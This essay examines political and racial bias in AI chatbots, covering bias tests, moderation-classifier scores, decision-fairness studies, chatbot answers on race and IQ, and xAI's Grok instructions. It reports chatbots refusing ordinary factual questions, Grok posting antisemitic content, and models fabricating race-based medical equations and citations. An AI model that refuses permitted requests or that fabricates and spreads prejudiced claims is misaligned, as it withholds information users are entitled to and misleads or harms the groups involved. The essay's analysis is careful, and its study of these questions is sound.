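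TrackingAI, a website by Maxim Lott, regularly gives the Political Compass Test to leading models. *AI Political Bias Tracker Reveals All Major Models Are Economically and Socially Leftist*, in the partisan National Pulse, reported early TrackingAI results. TrackingAI and Rozado share one of their questionnaires, so their agreement confirms that his results are repeatable but doesn't show that the questionnaire is sound.

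Users also overwhelmingly perceived popular models as left-leaning in research by Andrew Hall and two coauthors, which Harrison (2025) describes in an article for Stanford's business school. A small change to the prompt made many models more neutral.

In June 2026 the Washington Post published *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased? We tested them*. The Post told the chatbots to answer political questions in no more than 30 words, and found that ChatGPT gave only left-leaning arguments 80% of the time. A rerun of the test with two of the same models shows how much the instructions mattered:

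| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| The Post's instructions | 80% | 38% |
| No word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No style instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No style instructions, and no questions about fringe positions | 16% | 0% |

One of the fringe questions was whether the United States should conquer territory for its resources, which most Republicans would also oppose. Some lean remained even under the last set of conditions. The tester scored the overall slant of each answer and rated 67% of GPT-5.5's answers at least somewhat left of centre, compared with 16% of Claude's. The Post's headline figure exaggerated ChatGPT's one-sidedness, but it correctly showed a lean to the left.

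The political centre also differs by country, so a model can be moderate by Swedish standards and left-wing by American ones. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a test of six models before Sweden's election. Researchers gave them 77 kinds of writing task, such as opinion pieces and social media posts, on 107 issues. Across about 148,000 texts, five models were usually near the middle of Swedish politics. The exception was Grok, which Rozado had found closest to the American centre. It differed most on migration, crime and gender.

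### Insults and the moderation classifier

*Danger in the Machine* also contains an identity-swap test of OpenAI's moderation classifier. Rozado combined 356 negative adjectives with 19 sentence templates to make 6,764 insulting sentences, inserted each group's name in turn, and compared the average hate scores. Only the name changed, so any difference in the averages must come from the name.

| Comparison | Place among 78 group names (1st = highest average hate score) |
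|---|---|
| Race | "Blacks" 2nd, "Asians" 5th, "Hispanics" 16th, "African Americans" 19th, "Whites" 25th, "Native Americans" 26th |
| Sex | "Women" 21st, "Men" 51st |
| Party | "Democrats" 72nd, "Republicans" 77th |

Rozado's statistics imply that insults to women scored about 0.6 standard deviations higher than the same insults to men. The gap between Democrats and Republicans was smaller. He concluded that the classifier usually gave more protection to groups that the left regards as disadvantaged, but noted that it gave little to poor or elderly people and that it favoured Democrats, whom few people regard as disadvantaged. The label used for a group also affected its ranking. "Blacks" and "African Americans" are 17 places apart, while "African Americans" and "Whites" are only six apart.

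OpenAI had already published a likely reason for some of this. In *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World*, Markov, Zhang and colleagues (2022) report that an early version of the classifier classified the bare phrase "black women." as hateful with high confidence. To correct this, they generated training sentences from templates such as "[subject] is selfish", labelling them hateful if the subject was a demographic group and safe if it was an object, such as a black blanket. This was meant to teach the classifier that neither an insult nor a group's name is hateful by itself.

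Rozado's test sentences closely resemble those training examples. Groups that OpenAI used in its templates would probably score higher on his test than groups it left out, so his ranking may partly reproduce OpenAI's list of groups. Markov and colleagues define hateful content as abuse of "specific chosen groups", so some inequality was part of the policy. That policy is reasonably open to objection, since OpenAI could have protected men and women equally. But the test is weak evidence that the classifier learned a political outlook from the internet, and it gives no information about ChatGPT's factual answers, which come from a different model.

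OpenAI's rules allowed neutral statements about group identity, so a plain report of average test scores should have passed, but the classifier could still make mistakes. Markov and colleagues acknowledge that such systems wrongly flag harmless text about frequent targets of hate, and that theirs might score a sentence as more hateful because it contained the word "gay". A high score for "Blacks" can therefore block both insults to Black people and what Black people write about themselves. *Identity-related Speech Suppression in Generative AI Content Moderation* (2024) examines the second problem by checking whether moderation systems would remove stories about people's backgrounds and identities.

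Other classifiers have different patterns. Fasching and Lelkes, at the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg School for Communication, ran 1.3 million sentences through seven systems. Their results were more consistent across systems for race, gender and sexual orientation than for education and class. The test sentences also resembled real hate speech more than a bare adjective does. PsyPost cites one that calls a group "a drain on the system" and urges action.

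### Choosing between two people

Rozado's newest study, *Fairness in AI Decisions About People* (2026), examines models' decisions instead of their opinions. He gave 20 models pairs of documents, such as loan applications or medical reports, and asked them to choose one person from each pair. The person chosen received a benefit, such as a promotion, in 12 scenarios and a harm, such as an eviction, in the other 12. Each pair appeared twice with the sex or ethnicity labels swapped, so neither group had better documents overall.

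When the outcome was good, the models chose women 56.4% of the time. Without the field that stated the candidate's sex, they still chose women 54.1% of the time, probably because first names revealed it. When the outcome was bad, they chose men 51.3% of the time, close to equal. Position in the prompt had a slightly larger effect than sex. For good outcomes, the models chose the first candidate 57.2% of the time.

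Most models showed no statistically significant difference by ethnicity. In the pooled results, White candidates were very slightly less likely to receive a good outcome, but this difference disappeared when Rozado removed the ethnicity field. No model showed a significant difference in bad outcomes.

These results differ greatly from Arctotherium's exchange rates, in which one Black life equaled 8 to 20 White lives for several models. The two scenarios most like that test, choosing who would receive an organ transplant and who would get medical treatment first, were the only good outcomes in which the preference for women was not significant. Once models had relevant facts about each person, group labels made little difference. However, Rozado forced the models to choose, and he cites an earlier résumé study in which models chose women more often when comparing two candidates but rated men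 and women almost equally when assessing each candidate alone.

Averages can also hide unequal treatment. Fortune (2026) reported on racial disparities in Pymetrics' hiring algorithms, which are not chatbots. The researchers found that combining results across positions could hide a disadvantage in particular ones. Likewise, small overall differences in Rozado's data do not guarantee that every model is fair in every use.

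Bias against Black people can appear even when a prompt never mentions race. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, gave models texts in African American English and in standard American English. The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal cases, they were more likely to convict those speakers and sentence them to death. Rozado signalled race with labels and names, which developers may have trained models to treat carefully. Dialect is a subtler cue, so a model that treats Black candidates fairly in his test could still show bias in Hofmann's.

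### Political scores and accuracy on race and IQ

In his studies, Rozado never asked a model how large the IQ gap is or what causes it. The 11 tests in his 2024 paper contain 401 questions, and he scored each test as a whole, so there is no separate score for questions about group differences. Only one of the 62 statements in the Political Compass Test directly compares races: "our race has many superior qualities". This is a vague value judgement that a hereditarian could reject as readily as a critic of hereditarianism.

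The other questions are mostly about policy and values. According to Rozado, ChatGPT gave answers in 2023 that opposed the death penalty, favoured higher taxes on the wealthy, described White people as privileged and called for far more effort towards racial equality. The last two are the most relevant here because a model that gives such answers might also favour environmental explanations of the IQ gap. But most geneticists favour those explanations too, so this would not show that politics had made the model inaccurate.

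Two models with the same left-wing score could give completely different factual answers. One model's answer might include the published estimates of the gap, which range from about 11 to 16 points, and the reasons they differ, while the other's might be that there is no gap. RightWingGPT's training made it more conservative, but there is no particular reason to think it also made the model more accurate about intelligence tests.

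Political lean and accuracy might even increase together on some subjects. In *On the Relationship Between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay and colleagues (2024) trained reward models, which score possible answers during fine-tuning, only to prefer true statements. The models still tended to favour left-leaning ones. A left-leaning score is therefore not by itself a sign of dishonesty, though this result does not show that left-leaning answers about race are true.

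A researcher would have to measure political lean and mistakes about race and IQ in the same models to find out whether one predicts the other. The factual test could cover average scores, changes in the gap between groups and the limits of heritability, with an answer key agreed in advance. With 20 independent models, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.44 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. Models from the same company share data and training methods, so 20 of them would provide less evidence than this calculation assumes.

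## The demand that chatbots report the research, and the replies

Writers who want chatbots to report the research on group differences rarely set out their argument in full. It runs roughly like this:

1. Researchers have documented some average differences between races and between the sexes.
2. Chatbots withhold these findings or bury them in qualifications.
3. They do so more for some groups than for others.
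4. The silence is therefore political, and developers should end it.

Tezuka defends the underlying principle that research on group differences "should not be suppressed". In *New Kid In Town* (2025), the blogger Malcolm Pollack praises Grokipedia, Elon Musk's AI-written alternative to Wikipedia, for its "refreshingly frank" article on race and intelligence.

Average test scores differ, as hereditarians and their critics agree. The complaint that chatbots withhold information was also fair for early ones. Gizmodo gave five chatbots of the GPT-4 generation 20 prompts on subjects such as race, sex and violence, and found that many refused to give information that a Google search would turn up. Refusals are now less common. In *Opaque Epistemic Mediation*, Scarso, Noronha de Almeida and Pina (2026) tested more than 25 model versions on an ethnonationalist claim far more provocative than a table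 of averages, and only two ever refused.

Other testers' paired prompts and moderation scores provide some evidence of unequal treatment. The 100-question Just Facts test adds evidence about errors. According to Issues & Insights, ChatGPT answered 94% of questions correctly when the tempting falsehood came from the right, but 75% when it came from the left. Gemini and Claude had gaps in the same direction and Grok had one in the opposite direction, but only ChatGPT's was statistically significant.

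The argument is weak where it concludes that the silence is political. Gizmodo pointed out that a chatbot's answer looks much more like a statement by the company than a search result does. A company that wants to avoid a scandal therefore has a commercial reason to be cautious about race, whatever its employees' politics. But the demand does not depend on a political motive, because withholding a well-documented number is a fault in a chatbot's answer regardless of the cause.

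### Facts, values and unsettled facts

In *Danger in the Machine*, Rozado separately recommended that AI systems give facts on "empirically verifiable topics" and a range of legitimate viewpoints on contested questions of value. In his example, a chatbot may state that vaccines do not cause autism, but it should not take sides on abortion, immigration quotas or the death penalty.

The size of the IQ gap is a matter of fact, and what schools or employers should do about it is largely a matter of values. The cause of the gap is also a factual question, but nobody has yet been able to verify an answer. Rozado thought AI systems should not take a stance where the evidence "cannot conclusively adjudicate" the issue, which counts against a chatbot saying that genes explain half the gap, or none of it.

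An accurate answer would say that the evidence is incomplete but favours environmental causes. A chatbot therefore need not give the two explanations the equal weight it might give two moral positions on abortion.

### One question, three answers

Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "How big is the IQ gap between Black and White Americans, and what causes it?" Here are three invented replies.

| Type of reply | Example |
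|---|---|
| Refusal | "I can't compare the intelligence of racial groups. Every person deserves equal respect." |
| The gap and the state of the evidence | "Published estimates put the average gap at about 11 to 16 points, depending on the method, from data more than 20 years old. Nobody has measured how much of it, if any, is genetic. Most geneticists favour environmental explanations, such as differences in schooling, nutrition and health. A minority of researchers think genes explain a substantial part." |
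| Hereditarian explanation | "About 15 points. IQ is highly heritable, so most of the gap is genetic." |

The demand for direct reporting is a reason for chatbots to give the size of the gap, which neither side disputes in principle, and the state of the evidence, rather than refuse to answer. It does not justify the hereditarian reply, because the argument starts from documented differences and nobody has documented a genetic cause. Anyone defending that reply has to show that the genetic explanation is correct, and proving that chatbots are biased would not help. A reply that the gap is wholly environmental would also go beyond the evidence.

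If the person had asked only about the size of the gap, the chatbot could give the estimates and their date, and stop there.

Chatbots can distinguish a genetic contribution to differences between individuals from a genetic explanation of the gap between racial groups. In a reply posted by Covey (2025), a chatbot agreed that a 1996 report by the American Psychological Association had found a substantial genetic contribution to individual differences. It added that the report had not concluded that genes explain the racial gap, which does not follow from the finding about individuals.

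The opposite failure also occurs. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), a study of how ideology spreads beyond the training examples, gives examples from a fine-tuned model called Econ-Right. Asked only what it thought about Asian people, the model brought up average cognitive test scores and "group differences in behavioral traits with substantial heritability". It then suggested that changing people's environment could do little to equalise outcomes. The answer reads like a literature review, but it repeats the mistake of using heritability to explain a difference between groups.

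### Poor data that chatbots can repeat

Even a chatbot that repeats published numbers accurately can mislead people if the numbers are bad. The best-known example is the database of national IQs that Richard Lynn and Tatu Vanhanen first published in 2002. Lynn, a psychologist, called himself a "scientific racist". According to *Average IQ by Country*, a page by Riot IQ, which sells IQ tests, the 2019 version has measured figures for 131 countries and extrapolated figures for another 72. Angola's figure comes from 19 people, and Eritrea's from children in orphanages.

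With a standard deviation of 15 points, a random sample of 19 people has a margin of error of

1.96 × 15 / √19 ≈ 6.7 points

in either direction. Any bias in choosing those people would add to the error. For Eritrea, a larger sample of orphans would not help, because they may differ greatly from other children.

Retraction Watch's *Meet the researcher aiming to halt use of ‘fundamentally flawed’ database* describes a campaign by Rebecca Sear, a psychologist at Brunel University of London, to have journals retract papers that use Lynn's database. Sear has listed 174 of these papers and written to editors at 18 journals, with two retractions so far. Jelte Wicherts, a methodologist who coauthored a critique of the database in 2010, said that Lynn's selection of studies was unsystematic and biased towards his expectations. A later version by David Becker fixed some problems, but Wicherts still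 advises against using it until someone rigorously validates it.

Cremieux defends the database in *National IQs Are Valid*, arguing that a population with an average IQ of 70 would not resemble a group of people with severe intellectual disabilities, because its low scores would have different causes. This counters the objection that such averages are obviously absurd, but it does not show that any particular average is right. Thompson, another defender, points out in *Can Nations Have IQs?* that the figures agree with the results of international school tests, and quotes a favourable assessment that nonetheless calls for "a more systematic inclusion process".

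Agreement with school tests is only limited support for the database's accuracy, because its figures would still rise and fall with school results and national income even if it put every poor country 15 points too low. They could therefore be useful for a rough ranking but badly wrong about individual countries. In a reply to Cremieux, Stone noted that the database shows Singapore rising from 97 to 123 and Hong Kong from 105 to 114, and gave very large error margins as one possible explanation.

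WIRED reported in 2024 that AI search tools were repeating Lynn's national IQ figures. Many websites present these figures as settled measurements, so a tool that summarises search results can easily pick them up. The Google statement that Scientific American quoted, about the shortage of good pages for some queries, comes from WIRED's article. The finding is two years old and may not describe current tools, but it shows how a chatbot could answer directly, cite a source and still mislead the user.

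A long list of sources does not guarantee reliable sourcing either. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Grokipedia with the English Wikipedia and found that Grokipedia cites twice as many sources and relies more on academic ones, but a smaller share of its sources is reliable. It cites the Nazi website Stormfront 42 times, a tiny fraction of its total citations, while Wikipedia never cites it. In the Just Facts test, the four chatbots supplied 419 sources, of which only 46% existed and supported the answer, so a chatbot can get a fact right and still cite research that does not exist.

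### Giving authority to racist claims

Critics also worry that a chatbot makes racist ideas look scientific. Scarso and colleagues tested this with a statement modelled on the work of Frank Salter, who argues that ethnic groups have genetic interests. The statement began with kin selection, the mainstream idea that evolution can favour helping relatives because they share genes. It then treated ethnic groups as extended families and migration as genetic erosion. The researchers asked each model to rate the statement's scientific credibility from 0 to 100.

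In November 2025 the default "Fast" versions of Grok rated the statement at 70 to 75. Versions that reasoned before answering averaged a little over 50, and the other models rated it between 15 and 45. All the models correctly gave high ratings to a basic statement about evolution and very low ones to a discredited theory of inheritance, so general ignorance of biology does not explain Grok's result.

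The rating also depended on how people reached the model. In February 2026, Grok 4.1 Fast still gave 75 through the interface for programmers, but on the website it answered 0 in 13 of 15 runs. Scarso and colleagues interpret the zeros as a malfunction because they came without any reasoning. Someone who tested only one of these routes could conclude that Grok strongly favors ethnonationalism or that it strongly opposes it.

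Claude Opus 4.1 refused to rate the claim in all 15 runs on its website, saying that a number would make it look scientifically credible. Through the programmers' interface, it gave a rating of 25. Scarso and colleagues consider refusal the most defensible response and regret that later versions stopped refusing. They have a point about the number, because a single score mixes a sound premise about kin selection with an unsound conclusion about ethnic groups. But a chatbot can explain where the argument goes wrong without giving a score, which is more useful than refusing without explanation. The experiment measured only the models' answers, so it cannot show how much a high rating would influence readers.

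### Who decides what is debunked

A dispute about medicine shows why it is risky for a chatbot to dismiss a whole subject as debunked. In a *Digital Medicine* study, reported by the Associated Press in Fortune (2023), researchers asked four models about kidney function, lung capacity and skin thickness. All four failed, and some answers included fabricated race-based equations. The researchers warned that chatbots could spread false beliefs about biological differences between Black and White people.

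The Foundation for American Innovation's *Unpacking the Bias in Claims of AI Bias* (2023) accused the researchers of calling claims debunked when they were "at best 'disputed.'" The researchers had counted any claim of a racial difference in skin thickness as false, citing one study from 2000 that measured women's skin with callipers. The think tank found a 2022 meta-analysis in which White people's outer skin layer was thinner than that of African and Asian people at almost every site on the body. But a 2009 study it also quoted found no significant difference in that layer between African and White people. GPT-4 had summarized the evidence fairly when it told the think tank that findings conflicted and that variation within each group was large.

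The rebuttal is less convincing about kidneys. For years, doctors used a formula that adjusted estimates of kidney function for Black patients. The think tank quoted a 2020 paper's warning that without the adjustment, doctors would underestimate those patients' kidney function. But in 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new formula that does not use race. By 2023, a chatbot that presented the old formula as current advice was out of date, even if the warning had some merit. The rebuttal also does not address the fabricated equations, which would be wrong on either side's view of race in medicine.

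The right authority depends on the claim. Recent measurements can settle whether skin differs in thickness, but what doctors should do also depends on current guidelines. Claims about race and IQ need similar care. Heritability within groups does not mathematically imply a genetic gap between them, so it is accurate to call that inference debunked. For the broader idea that genes contribute something to the gap, "unproven" is more accurate, and "not supported by good evidence" is better still.

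### Grok's instructions

xAI has come closest to building the demand into a chatbot. Over the 4 July weekend in 2025, it told Grok not to "shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", according to Czopek (2025), in *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*. Grok then posted antisemitic comments and invoked Hitler.

The Decoder reported that xAI apologised, took Grok offline for a time and blamed an outdated instruction that had led Grok to mirror the tone of posts on X, even extremist ones. Because Grok had several new or unwanted instructions at once, the incident cannot show how much harm the line about political incorrectness did by itself. It does show that permission to offend does not enable a model to distinguish true but unpopular claims from popular slurs.

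xAI removed the permission from Grok 3, but Grok 4's instructions still allowed politically incorrect statements if they were well supported, as The Decoder reported. The company then seems to have removed it there too, according to BusinessGhana's *xAI says it has fixed Grok 4’s problematic responses*, and told Grok to look for sources representing all sides. Willison (2025) drew attention to another new line, which required Grok's answers to come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of "past Grok, Elon Musk, or xAI".

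These edits could change Grok's politics within days. The Decoder reports that in a New York Times test, xAI's updates had moved Grok's answers to the right on more than half the questions by 11 July. The shift was strongest on government and the economy, while Grok still leaned left on social topics such as abortion and discrimination. Instructions that change answers on tax may therefore have little effect on answers about race.

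In *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform*, Miller (2026) reports that xAI called Grok 4.20 "the only non-woke AI in existence" in March 2026. The evidence was a set of screenshots in which Grok answered "No" when asked whether America is on stolen land and whether Donald Trump is racist, and "yes" when asked whether Trump was right to authorise a strike on Iran. Other chatbots called some of these questions too complex for a one-word answer.

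These replies show that Grok was willing to take sides, which is different from reporting facts. Rozado wanted chatbots to stay neutral on questions like whether a military strike was right. None of the three questions concerned a measured group difference, so the screenshots can't be used to judge how accurately Grok 4.20 would answer a question on race and IQ.

### The rules at OpenAI and Anthropic

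OpenAI has accepted much of the demand in principle. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's public Model Spec as its formal framework for how its models should behave. When OpenAI announced an earlier revision, it wrote that "no idea is inherently off limits for discussion" as long as the model does not cause significant harm, and it encouraged thoughtful answers to sensitive questions without promoting an agenda. Maginative's *7 Key Takeaways from OpenAI’s New Model Spec Update* quotes a more direct statement that "refusing to discuss a topic is itself a form of agenda."

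Under these rules, ChatGPT should give the published estimates of the IQ gap. But companies that build on OpenAI's models can customise them within limits, so a homework app could still decline the question.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Miller that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses show detectable political bias. That figure covers all kinds of conversation, most of them unrelated to politics. If one response in 20,000 were about race and IQ, and every one of those were biased, they would make up only 0.005% of all responses. The company's figure could therefore be accurate whether ChatGPT's answers on this subject are good or terrible.

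Anthropic aims for what it calls "political even-handedness". Fortune (2025) reported that this means treating competing viewpoints with equal depth and engagement. The rule is sensible for a debate about affirmative action, but a model that applied it mechanically to the cause of the IQ gap could produce false balance. Anthropic also trains Claude on a statement of values that it calls a constitution, where it concedes that Claude's behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". Chatbots therefore have to be tested to find out whether they behave as their companies' published rules intend.

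### The US order on "woke AI"

On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order called *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. The faults it is meant to prevent include suppressing or distorting facts about race or sex. In December 2025 the White House budget office issued guidance on applying these principles to contracts and gave agencies until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies.

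The order covers government purchases and does not regulate the answers that chatbots give the public. It may still influence those answers, since a developer that wants federal contracts has a reason to avoid a reputation for bias. Fortune noted that Anthropic publicised its work on even-handedness while the administration intensified its campaign.

The order supports hereditarians less on the cause of the IQ gap than its title might suggest. Its definition of truthfulness includes acknowledging uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. A model would fall short of that standard if it refused to give the average scores or confidently attributed the gap to genes.
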